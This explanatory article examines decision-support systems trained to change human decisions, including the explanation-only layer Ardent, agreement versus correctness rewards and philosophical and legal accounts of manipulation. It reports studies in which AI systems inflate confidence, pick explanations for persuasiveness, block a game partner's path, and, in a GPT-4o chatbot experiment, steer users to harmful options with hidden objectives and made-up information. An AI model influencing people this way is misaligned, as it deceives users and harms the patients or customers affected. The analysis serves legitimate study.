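# Manipulation by AI decision-support systems trained to change human decisions, and the proposal to let them argue only through explanations

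## What does it mean to train a decision-support system to change decisions?

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action to a person who makes the final decision. A hospital might use one to suggest which patients need a drug, and a court might use one to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers usually train these systems to predict the right answer and let people decide how to use the prediction. Some researchers also record what people decide after seeing a recommendation and train the software on that record, so that it gets better at changing decisions.

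Software trained to change decisions could help a doctor who would otherwise ignore good advice. It could also persuade the doctor of more than the evidence supports, which is the worry about manipulation. One proposed safeguard is an explanation-only channel, which lets the system argue for its recommendation only by showing explanations of the model's reasoning. Whether this works depends a good deal on how the system is trained and what the training rewards.

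### The model, the clinician and the layer between them

A clinician might examine a patient with a suspected infection and plan to send her home without antibiotics. A model trained on past patient records recommends antibiotics, but the clinician makes the final decision.

Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, split a situation like this into three parts. The support model takes in the patient's details and outputs a recommendation. The clinician works from the same details, makes the decision, and is the only one of the three who can prescribe. A layer between them, which Chan and colleagues call a meta-system, controls what the clinician sees, such as the bare recommendation, a confidence figure, one explanation or several.

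A consultation then runs in a fixed order. The clinician states an intended decision, the model's recommendation appears, the layer supplies material about it, and the clinician makes a final decision, which may match the recommendation, the original intention or neither. The software logs each step, and with enough logs an algorithm can estimate which material tends to change which clinician's decisions. This training takes place in the layer and can leave the model unchanged, so an audit that checked only the model's accuracy would miss it.

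Much of what the layer can show is explanation. An explainer is a method that takes a case and a model and produces an explanation of the model's output. When the model is too complex for anyone to read directly, the explanation is post-hoc, meaning that the explainer computes it after the fact. Chan and colleagues draw on three kinds:

- Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For the patient above, it might give a large positive score to her white cell count and a small negative one to her normal temperature.
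- Explanation by similar examples shows past cases that the model represents as close to this one, such as two earlier patients with nearly the same blood results who turned out to have bacterial infections.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the output. With a lower white cell count, say, the model would have recommended no antibiotics.

Any of these could accompany the same recommendation for the same patient. A clinician who dismisses a list of scores may still think about the two earlier patients. An algorithm can learn to choose which explanation the layer shows.

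### Why designers want influence at all

A decision-support system that never changed a decision could never correct a mistake, and correcting mistakes is the main reason to install one. Chan and colleagues go further and say that a system with no influence on what people do would be pointless. That is slightly too strong, since such a system might still reassure a clinician or save her some time.

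People don't always use good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered 37.0% of a set of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers. The experimenters had told them that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate on these questions, participants would have done far better by copying its answers. Adding explanations left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made participants more confident.

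People may reject good AI advice partly because they overrate themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju. Participants who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI recommendations they should have accepted.

Researchers call this underreliance, which means rejecting the system's advice when it is right, as when the patient has a bacterial infection and the clinician sends her home anyway. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong, as when the patient has a virus and the clinician prescribes antibiotics because the screen recommended them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both using only the cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Among these, overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people switch to, and underreliance is the share of right recommendations that they don't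 switch to.

A designer who wants to reduce underreliance has to make the clinician switch to the model's recommendation more often. But a display that makes her switch when the model is right may work equally well when the model is wrong.

### What the training rewards

An agreement reward is a training signal that counts a success whenever the person takes the recommended action, whether or not that action is right. A correctness reward counts a success whenever the final decision is right, regardless of who proposed it. The table shows how each reward scores the four ways the disagreement over antibiotics can end.

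| Model's advice | Clinician's final decision | Agreement reward | Correctness reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Switches to the advice | 1 | 1 | Corrected mistake |
| Right | Keeps her own decision | 0 | 0 | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Switches to the advice | 1 | 0 | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Keeps her own decision | 0 | 1 | Sound rejection |

Where the advice is right, the rewards are identical. Where it is wrong, they are exact opposites. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose the model is right in a share *c* of disagreements. The clinician switches in a share *s* of the cases where the model is right and in a share *w* of the cases where it is wrong. Then:

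agreement = *c·s* + (1 − *c*)·*w*

correctness = *c·s* + (1 − *c*)·(1 − *w*)

Raising *s* improves both scores. Raising *w* improves agreement but reduces correctness by the same amount. Suppose there are 100 disagreements and the model is right in 70 of them. A layer that persuades the person every time scores 100 on agreement and results in 70 correct decisions. A more selective layer persuades the person in 60 of the 70 cases where the model is right and in only 5 of the 30 where it is wrong. It scores 65 on agreement but results in 85 correct decisions. An algorithm that maximises agreement will select the first layer, even though it leads to 15 more errors.

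The agreement reward is practical because the software can log at once whether the clinician prescribed antibiotics. Whether the patient needed them may become clear only days later, or never. Chan and colleagues built a system called Ardent that learns only from the final action, with agreement as its objective. They restrict it to explanations to guard against manipulation.

Researchers often show the same confusion when they evaluate these systems. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight that reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Final accuracy is a better measure but still coarse, because a clinician who always copies a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the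 time, without distinguishing its good recommendations from its bad ones.

That last problem is a reason to consider aims beyond the decision at hand, such as what the person learns. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) analyses an algorithm that selects which information a person considers. For example, software might propose diagnostic tests for a doctor to interpret. The most informative test may be one whose importance the doctor underrates. Proposing it can make her decisions less accurate at first but more accurate once she has learned to read it. Proposing a test that fits her existing understanding avoids the early loss of accuracy but teaches her little. In their model, the algorithm favours the informative test more when it gives more weight to the future or when the person learns faster. A layer with this aim may accept worse decisions today,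 which is sensible for training a doctor but harder to justify to the patient she is treating now.

### Early systems and what followed

Between 2022 and 2024, three research groups used different methods, none involving an agreement reward, to show that software can learn to change what people do.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, worked on the confidence figure. They asked people to date paintings, recognise cities, spot sarcasm and guess incomes, then showed them advice and let them revise. (The averaged answers of an earlier group of people stood in for an AI's output.) Participants adjusted their answer only about half the time. From these data the researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice at all and another to predict how far the answer would move. They then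 searched for the way of displaying confidence that would, according to the two networks, make people's final answers most accurate. The formula was:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α*|*A*| + *β*))

Here *A* is the advice's original confidence on a log-odds scale. The search adjusts *α* and *β*, which change the confidence but never the recommended answer. Setting *α* to 1 and *β* to 0 gives the original confidence, and raising *β* to 1 turns 55% into about 77%.

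The search settled on inflated confidence figures. Among new participants in Britain, these led to higher final accuracy than the honest figures did, by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI "can mislead the user" and say that the method is not suitable for practical use. They had rewarded correct final answers throughout, so rewarding correctness does not guarantee an honest display. The gain also depended on the advice being more accurate than people's own answers, which it generally was. The researchers did not test experts, and it is far from clear that inflated confidence would help clinicians as it helped laypeople dating paintings.

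A later study, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), reports that people's confidence in themselves drifts towards the confidence an AI displays. This helps people who are underconfident and less sure than the AI, but it can make other people's self-assessment worse. Inflated confidence figures might therefore distort how a clinician judges her own competence as well as the model's. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence was enough to help people follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that decision-makers can more efficiently learn the best policy for using an AI when its confidence is aligned with their confidence in their own predictions. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) applied the idea of a learned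 model of human behaviour, previously used for confidence figures, to explanations.

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained software to influence people without first running a separate experiment on influence. Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding outcomes, and the offline version learns from a fixed log of past behaviour instead of by trial and error on people. Their log came from pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about preparing and delivering soup. In one test, the reward doubled if the human partner delivered the soup. The software learned to leave a plate on the counter beside the partner, who in one recorded game dropped an onion and plated the soup. Nobody in the log had done this on purpose, but some players had put plates down and others had picked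 up plates that lay nearby, and the algorithm combined the two behaviours. In another test, where tomato soup earned double the reward, the software learned to block the partner's way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes.

Only ten people played with these agents, and a kitchen game is very different from clinical work. Still, the researchers rewarded only results (which soup the pair delivered, or which player delivered it), not tactics such as leaving a plate on the counter or blocking a path. The agents learned to influence their partners because the reward depended on what the partners did, much as a recommendation affects treatment through the clinician's decision. Hong and colleagues warn that influence can do real harm when a system is trained on the wrong objective, as they say it already has in recommender systems.

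*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) applied the technique to decision support. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, a task designed to resemble choosing a treatment. For each question, the software picked one of four types of help: none, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The reward was (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*, where *p* is a correct answer now, *d* is a correct answer later without help, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The training log came from 142 people.

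In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people whose help came from the accuracy-trained policy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups outperformed the AI. In the second experiment, participants who disliked effortful thinking scored 77%, compared with the AI's 73%. The policy achieved this largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong, which it could do because the researchers had told it when the AI was wrong. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and no hospital could reproduce it. For people who disliked effortful thinking, the policy also often showed a button for requesting help in those cases. This had nearly the same effect as withholding help, because they pressed the button only 21% of the time.

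Learning proved harder to train for. The learning policy beat the accuracy policy only among those same reluctant thinkers, and only in the first experiment, not the second. Later work has kept the idea of choosing among types of help. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, the software estimates a user's cognitive limits and then does nothing, suggests an action or reminds the user of an earlier observation. Its reward balances the benefit of helping against the disruption of interrupting the user.

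Buçinca and colleagues also tested a fixed policy of showing explanations and never a recommendation. This differs from an explanation-only channel, where the clinician does see the recommendation. Participants who disliked effortful thinking learned more with explanations alone than with recommendations and explanations together, but they also overrelied more. Both differences were only just statistically significant. Many researchers had expected less reliance on bad advice, because people who must work out the answer for themselves would think harder. The explanations behind the wrong suggestions were factually correct but irrelevant. For example, an explanation might support running for someone who wanted to become more flexible, because it would push them to the highest intensity they could manage. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that some participants may have engaged with explanations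 like this one and found them plausible.

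## When does changing a decision become manipulation?

Some of the explanations in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments were factually correct but irrelevant. Nobody had selected them for their persuasiveness. A layer trained on an agreement reward does select explanations for their persuasiveness, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make it manipulative.

Suppose two patients have suspected infections, and the same clinician plans to send both home without antibiotics. The model recommends antibiotics for both. According to the layer's logs, this clinician ignores feature scores but often changes her mind when she sees similar past cases. Both times, the layer shows her two genuine cases of earlier patients who had bacterial infections, and she prescribes antibiotics. One patient does have a bacterial infection, but the other has a virus, so the drugs can only cause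 side effects.

### Hidden influence

The most influential account equates manipulation with hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, describe manipulation as covertly subverting another person's power to decide. Their later article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They call influence hidden when the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it.

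The clinician knows that software is advising her, and she can see the two past cases. She doesn't know that the layer selected them because cases like these tend to sway her, and she can't find that out from the screen. On this account the layer manipulated her both times, whatever was wrong with the patients. The weakness it exploited might be a habit of giving a couple of vivid cases too much weight. If the hospital told her how the layer selects cases, the influence would no longer be hidden, so strictly speaking it would no longer be manipulation, even if she went on prescribing as before.

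That result is one reason to doubt the account. Another is that nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious to their target, and most people would still call them manipulative. The philosopher Michael Klenk also worries that if victims can undo manipulation by becoming aware of it, institutions may put their effort into educating victims when they should be disciplining manipulators. A hospital could hold a training session about the layer, change nothing else, and blame the clinician for the next mistake.

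Susser and colleagues also argue that hidden influence undermines autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs to be tested empirically. Even after being manipulated, the clinician may be just as able to make up her own mind about the next patient.

### Influence indifferent to reasons

Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer aims to be effective but didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. For example, a politician manipulates voters if he puts foreign-looking people in an advertisement to stir up hatred, because he didn't choose the picture to show voters why they should vote for him. Klenk called such influence "careless" in *(Online) Manipulation*, but he now prefers "indifferent" because manipulators often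 plan with great care.

Both consultations count as manipulation, including the one that got a sick patient the right drug, because the layer selected the two past cases for their effect on the clinician. This holds even if the cases gave her a good reason to prescribe. Klenk accepts that manipulation can benefit its target. He also accepts that someone who honestly tries to reveal reasons and fails has not manipulated anyone. If a developer had chosen similar cases because they seemed the clearest way to inform clinicians, and this clinician had misread them, she would not have been manipulated, even if she prescribed for the virus.

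It is less clear whose aims matter when software does the selecting. One could trace the indifference to designers who rewarded agreement without enough care for how the layer would get it.

### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys a wider range of accounts. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis. The clinician looked at two cases and thought about them, so nothing bypassed her reasoning with either patient. A looser version covers all non-rational influence, including graphic pictures of what smoking does to people, which don't seem clearly manipulative.

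Trickery accounts fit her situation better. In these accounts, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or too much attention to something barely relevant. The fault is clear in the virus case, because the clinician came to believe in a bacterial infection that wasn't there. Her conclusion about the infected patient was true, but she may have reached it by treating two selected cases as typical. Claudia Mills describes manipulators as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, which could fit both consultations. Mills also requires that the manipulator know the reasons are bad, and it is hard to say that the layer knows this. Other philosophers require only that the mental state be objectively faulty.

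Manipulation can also be pressure. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a patient isn't convinced that he should take a drug, but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. A hospital could put similar pressure on the clinician by counting how often she overrides the model. She might then prescribe for both patients without changing her mind about either diagnosis.

Noggle's own proposal, the mistake account, tries to cover both trickery and pressure. On this account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgement. The layer therefore did not manipulate the clinician into treating the infected patient if the past cases were good evidence and she weighed them properly.

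The decision-support layer has to show something, and whatever it shows will influence the decision-maker, but that doesn't justify choosing displays for their influence. Surgeons also can't avoid influencing patients. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear about a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, and the surgeon has to mention one of them first. Noggle compares this kind of influence to bumping into people in a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help doing that, but it doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

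### Criteria for AI systems

Most of these accounts assume a human manipulator. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that learn to manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to. (This is Alan Chan, not the Chan who built Ardent.) The paper proposes four criteria, which apply to the two consultations as follows.

| Criterion | Meaning | Patient with a bacterial infection | Patient with a virus |
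|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person raises the system's reward in training | Present | Present |
| Intent | The system acts as if planning how its influence will serve an objective | Probably present | Probably present |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour or beliefs | High | High |
| Harm | Someone would have been better off without the influence | None | Unnecessary drugs |

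Carroll and colleagues use a diagram of causes and effects to find incentives. The system has an incentive to influence the clinician if a path runs from its action, through her decision, to the reward. Such a path exists under both an agreement reward and a correctness reward, because both depend on her final decision. An incentive to influence people is therefore not enough for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it never changed what students believed.

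Intent in this sense does not require consciousness. One proposed test is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If the clinician stopped responding to past cases and retraining led the layer to show her counterfactuals instead, that would be evidence of intent. The criterion is meant to exclude accidents, such as a persuasive display that the software tried at random early in training.

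Covertness is hard to measure. Asking people whether software influenced them can prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of for influence to count as covert. The clinician knows that the system is running but not how the developers trained it.

The layer did the same thing in both consultations, and the two patients differ only in whether they were harmed, so a definition that required harm would make manipulation depend partly on luck. The harm also falls on the patient rather than on the clinician whom the layer influenced.

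Carroll and colleagues point out that people can manipulate others with true statements. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. Requiring every explanation to be accurate would not prevent this.

### Can transparency itself manipulate?

Explanations are a form of transparency, which people usually propose as a way to prevent hidden influence. Wang's *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) argues that disclosing how an algorithm works can also be a way of controlling people. The main example is the FICO credit score, which over 90% of American lenders use. Borrowers can find out that paying bills on time improves their score. According to Wang, they come to see this as a natural rule of responsible behaviour and stop asking whether the scoring is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders benefit because their customers become more disciplined. Wang concludes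 that transparency can manipulate people by exploiting their vulnerability where power is unequal.

Klenk accepts the conclusion but rejects the argument. He says following norms is an ordinary human trait, and it is odd to call it a vulnerability. Accurate information about an unfair system also doesn't make borrowers worse off than the system already had, and keeping the criteria secret would hardly help them. Exploiting a vulnerability isn't enough for manipulation anyway, since a manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits a weakness without hiding anything.

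Klenk thinks his own account better explains what can go wrong. On this account, an explanation that a company publishes to satisfy a regulator or gain customers' trust is manipulative if the company didn't design it to reveal reasons. The judgment depends on why the company chose that particular means, which may differ from why it decided to be transparent. For example, a company sincerely committed to openness might still choose videos over text because videos will make customers like the company more.

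This is a serious problem for an explanation-only channel such as Ardent's. On Klenk's account, a good reason for allowing only explanations doesn't justify choosing among them by whether people end up agreeing. His objection to Wang doesn't solve the problem either, because a clinician can be worse off for seeing two persuasive cases instead of a balanced set, even if borrowers may be no worse off for knowing the rules of an unfair score.

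Ulrik Franke has questioned how much manipulation through transparency matters. According to Wang's reply, *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?* (2023), Franke claims that such manipulation need not be good or bad, and that people can reasonably take different attitudes to it. Klenk notes that Franke contrasts Socrates' warning about the unexamined life with Whitehead's praise for operations we can perform without thinking. A clinician who examined every recommendation from scratch would have time for very few patients. Wang maintains that we have a moral duty to care about the manipulative potential of transparency, while still building transparency into algorithms.

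Franke later objected on political grounds that preventing manipulative transparency means promoting what Isaiah Berlin called positive liberty, roughly the freedom to live as one's higher self would. Authorities can abuse that ideal by claiming to know what people's higher selves want. In *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, Klenk (2024) replies that his account concerns how people influence each other and doesn't dictate what anyone should believe. He adds that a manipulative explanation may still be permissible, for instance if it happens to inform people well. So even if the layer did manipulate the clinician into treating the infected patient, the hospital would still have to decide whether to keep using it.

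### Comparing belief with evidence

We may be able to evaluate decision-support systems without settling these disputes. According to Noggle, Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethicists can often do without an agreed definition of manipulation. They can instead identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. A central complaint about decision-support systems is that they leave people more confident than they should be.

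A workable test compares the belief that a system induces with the warranted belief, meaning the confidence a person should have given what the evidence shows, including how the system selected it. Let *b* be the clinician's confidence that a patient needs antibiotics after she has seen the display, and let *w* be the warranted confidence. The error is then:

error = *b* − *w*

A positive error means she is too confident in the recommendation, and a negative one means she is not confident enough. If the error is close to zero, the display has not misled her about the evidence, however much it changed her mind. If she was already overconfident before the display appeared, the layer is responsible only for any overconfidence it added.

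The selection rule affects *w*. Two past cases of bacterial infection are fairly good evidence if the layer always shows the two closest matches, but weaker evidence if it searches the records for cases that favour antibiotics, even though the screen would look the same.

The result of the test doesn't always match the patient's outcome. If the evidence supported only a strong suspicion of infection and the clinician became certain, the layer made her too confident, even in the case of the patient who was infected. For the patient with the virus, the evidence may have suggested bacteria, and if she believed no more than it supported, which she may have, her decision was reasonable but unlucky.

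A simpler approach is to measure how far beliefs move, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) does in research on manipulative chatbots. But a clinician who corrects a mistake also changes her belief. Carroll and colleagues make the same objection to treating any large change from a person's starting point as harmful, since people also change without being manipulated, often for the better. Estimating how the person would have changed without the system requires a contestable choice about what "without the system" means. Using warranted belief avoids both problems, but someone has to work out what the evidence supports, which an experimenter who wrote the cases can often do and a hospital often can't.

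The test also misses some kinds of manipulation. If the clinician prescribes because she fears a reprimand, her beliefs may still be accurate. A system might also change her decision by changing her preferences, making her care more about missing an infection and less about overusing antibiotics, without creating any false belief about the patient. The system could also bring her to the right level of confidence by bad means, such as flattery or an irrelevant case, and Klenk would call that manipulation.

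It can also err in the other direction. A clinician might misread a clear, honest explanation and become overconfident without anyone having manipulated her. A large error is therefore evidence of a problem, and it matters to the patient whatever its cause, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

### What unrestricted persuasion can do

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a system has no restrictions on what it can say. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional scenarios and to one of three chatbots, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each scenario had four options, one clearly best and three harmful. For someone choosing a fitness tracker, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one over budget and one with costly subscription fees. Participants rated the options, talked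 to the chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

The neutral chatbot was told to act in the user's interest. The manipulative one was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user to a hidden target option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third chatbot had the same instructions as the manipulative one, plus a list of established psychological tactics. The points existed only in the prompt, so this was not reinforcement learning, but like an agreement reward, they favoured a set choice whether or not it was good for the user.

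| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with listed tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful shifts in financial decisions, 62.3% with the manipulative chatbot and 35.8% with the neutral one, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made little difference to these rates, which suggests that a hidden objective was enough and that the model could work out its own tactics.

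Most participants noticed nothing wrong. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% described the manipulative chatbot as helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. When the chatbot had the listed tactics, 28.9% mentioned such signs.

The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants read ready-made requests about unbranded products. They had no money at stake and knew they were in an experiment. People might be more careful with their own savings, or with a patient. Over a quarter of the neutral chatbot's financial cases ended in a harmful shift, so not every harmful shift should be counted as manipulation.

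Limiting these chatbots to explanations would block much of what they did. In financial scenarios, the chatbot with the list appealed to good feelings ("pleasure induction") in 29.8% of its responses and made up information in 3.9%. Neither tactic explains a model's reasoning. But the chatbot also diverted attention in 23.1% of its responses, and a system that can only select explanations might still do this by leaving some out.

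### The European ban

The test in European law is stricter than any of the philosophical accounts. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. It must lead that person to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. The ban has applied since February 2025.

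The rule's reference to someone else matters in medicine because it covers a patient harmed through a clinician's decision. The threshold of significant harm still excludes a great deal. One unnecessary course of antibiotics probably wouldn't meet it, but persuading a clinician to withhold treatment from a patient with a dangerous infection could. A system that regularly left clinicians slightly overconfident might never break the rule.

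"Purposefully" is hard to apply to software that learned its methods from a reward. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, proposed interpreting the word through incentives, intent and covertness. As in Carroll and colleagues' account, intent would mean a systematic pattern of behaviour in pursuit of an outcome and would not require humanlike reasoning. A layer that repeatedly selected misleading cases because they produced agreement could meet this definition, but one that did so once by chance would not.

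The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. They describe persuasion as being open about the system's aims and how it works, providing relevant and accurate information, and supporting people's ability to choose freely. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. A system that argues only through explanations could meet the requirement of accuracy, but not of openness if a hospital never told its clinicians that the system selects explanations to win their agreement.

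## How does an explanation-only channel work?

Ardent is a software layer that argues for a model's recommendation only by showing explanations. Chan and colleagues presented it in December 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. When a user disagrees with the model, Ardent picks explanations of the model's prediction and shows them one at a time. It can't write its own arguments, flatter the user or inflate the model's confidence.

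### Why allow only explanations?

People and models tend to make different mistakes. A model may be more accurate than an expert on most cases but occasionally fail in a way that its developers missed and the expert would spot at once. Chan and colleagues conclude that in high-stakes work the expert should always take the final action. They also expect experts to dismiss good advice when they can't see the reasons for it, so they want the system to make a case for the model.

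A system that argues for a decision may manipulate the person making it. Chan and colleagues worry about recommender systems, which they say can shift people's preferences, and about inflated confidence figures like those Vodrahalli and colleagues tested. Chan and colleagues therefore propose limiting the system's arguments to explainability methods, to "minimise the chance for manipulation".

An explainer is meant to work from the model itself, so its output should look sensible when the model has good grounds for a recommendation and foolish when it doesn't. Suppose the model recommends antibiotics because of a patient's high white cell count. Feature attribution should give the count a large score, which gives the clinician a reason to reconsider. If the model recommends them because of the ward that sent the blood sample, feature attribution should show that too, and she can ignore the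 advice. Even if the explanation doesn't expose a bad recommendation, she can still refuse to prescribe.

Chan and colleagues use the modest word "minimise", and they neither define manipulation nor measure it. Their rule limits what Ardent may show but still lets it choose the order of the explanations, and five explainers can appear in 120 different orders.

Other designs have changed more than the order of presentation. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) discusses a robot that presented explanations of share price forecasts to people in a trading simulator. When a model of the user predicted that emphasis would bring the user's trades closer to the AI's choice, the robot raised its voice, swung its left arm and lit up the LEDs around its eyes. The explanations stayed the same, so a rule about content alone would have allowed this.

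Ideally, the layer would detect whether the clinician or the model was right. If the clinician was right, it could help her ignore the recommendation, for example by pointing out that the model's training data contained few patients like this one. If the model was right, it could try to persuade her. Chan and colleagues describe this ideal as very challenging, and Ardent doesn't attempt it. Ardent argues for the model's recommendation in every disagreement, and the clinician has to use the explanations to judge whether the advice is good.

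Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Ardent implicitly assumes either the person or the model is right. This is always true when they disagree about a yes-or-no question. With ten possible answers, both can be wrong, and Ardent could then move the person from one wrong answer to another.

### How an explanation changes a belief

As usual, the person states an intended action and then sees the model's recommendation. Ardent then shows her explanations in an order it chooses, until she stops asking for more and takes a final action.

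To learn from these interactions, Ardent needs an account of what an explanation does to the person who reads it. Chan and colleagues assume that she starts with some degree of belief in each possible action and that every explanation multiplies those beliefs:

new belief in *a* ∝ old belief in *a* × *t* × *q*(*e*, *x*, *a*)

Here *a* is an action, *e* is the explainer, *x* is the case and *t* is the explanation's place in the sequence, starting from 1. The important quantity is *q*, which Chan and colleagues call a propensity: how likely the person thinks she would be to see this explanation if *a* were the right action. The sign ∝ means one rescales the results so that the beliefs add up to 1.

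Suppose the clinician thinks there is a 30% chance that her patient needs antibiotics. Ardent shows her two similar past cases, which she considers four times as likely to turn up if the patient needs antibiotics as if not. Multiplying her initial beliefs by these relative likelihoods gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for antibiotics and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 against. Dividing 1.2 by the total of 1.9 gives her new belief, 63%. If she then sees a counterfactual that she considers twice as likely if the patient needs antibiotics, her belief rises to 77%.

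The factor *t* makes no difference. For the counterfactual, *t* is 2, which doubles the figures for and against antibiotics, but the rescaling removes the doubling. Chan and colleagues may have wanted later explanations to count for more, but under the formula as printed, the same set of explanations leads to the same belief in any order. Order matters only because the person may stop before she has seen them all.

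The formula also multiplies in each explanation at full weight, even when two largely repeat each other. A person who sees two sets of feature scores that highlight the same blood result might reasonably give the second very little weight.

Apart from *t*, this is Bayes' rule with the clinician's impressions in place of the true probabilities. If her impressions are accurate, and she allows for how Ardent selected what she sees, she will reach the warranted belief. But Ardent works just as well if her impressions are inaccurate. A *q* of 4 could mean that the past cases are strong evidence, or that she habitually gives too much weight to past cases. The log would be the same either way, and Ardent would respond by showing her more past cases.

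Chan and colleagues then assume that the person takes each action with a probability equal to her belief in it. A clinician who is 77% sure of antibiotics would prescribe them in 77% of such consultations, rather than in all of them. This makes her behaviour noisy, so Ardent has to learn from many decisions.

### How Ardent learns what is convincing

Ardent learns from an agreement reward, which counts how often the final action matches the model's recommendation. Some earlier systems for choosing explanations asked people which explanation they trusted, and others tested whether people could predict the model's output after reading one. Chan and colleagues argue that people may find an explanation clear or likeable without getting any use from it, and that a changed decision is better evidence of usefulness. A changed decision is better evidence that the explanation influenced the person,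 but whether that influence was useful depends on whether the person changed to the right answer.

Ardent's learning problem resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to try several slot machines to find out which pays best but loses money on each bad one. Ardent chooses among explainers instead of machines, and its reward is agreement. Its problem is harder because several explanations may come before a single decision, and Ardent observes only the decision. If the clinician looks at feature scores, then at similar cases, and then prescribes, either could have convinced her.

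Ardent uses a standard method called Thompson sampling. It keeps many guesses about the propensities and weights each by how well it fits past decisions. At the start of each interaction, it draws one guess at random, with probability based on the weights, and acts as if that guess were true. It then shows the explainers in order of their propensity for the recommended action, highest first. Early on, the guesses differ a lot, so Ardent tries many orders. As the guesses converge, it settles on the order that seems to work best for this person.

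A technical weakness of the ranking is that it would put an explainer that scored 10 for antibiotics and 10 against ahead of one that scored 4 for and 1 against, although only the second would change the clinician's mind. Her decisions can reveal the ratio between scores but not their absolute size. The ranking therefore depends partly on the starting guesses, which have to keep different explainers' scores on a comparable scale.

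After the final action, Ardent updates its guesses:

new weight of a guess ∝ old weight × probability the guess gave to the action taken

Suppose Ardent has just two guesses, equally weighted, about how seeing similar cases affects the clinician with a 30% belief in antibiotics. On guess A, the cases multiply her odds in favor of antibiotics by 4, so she should prescribe 63% of the time. On guess B, they have no effect, so she should still prescribe 30% of the time. If she prescribes after seeing the cases, the weight of A rises from 50% to 68%. If she refuses, it falls to about 34%. The calculation does not depend on whether the patient had a bacterial infection.

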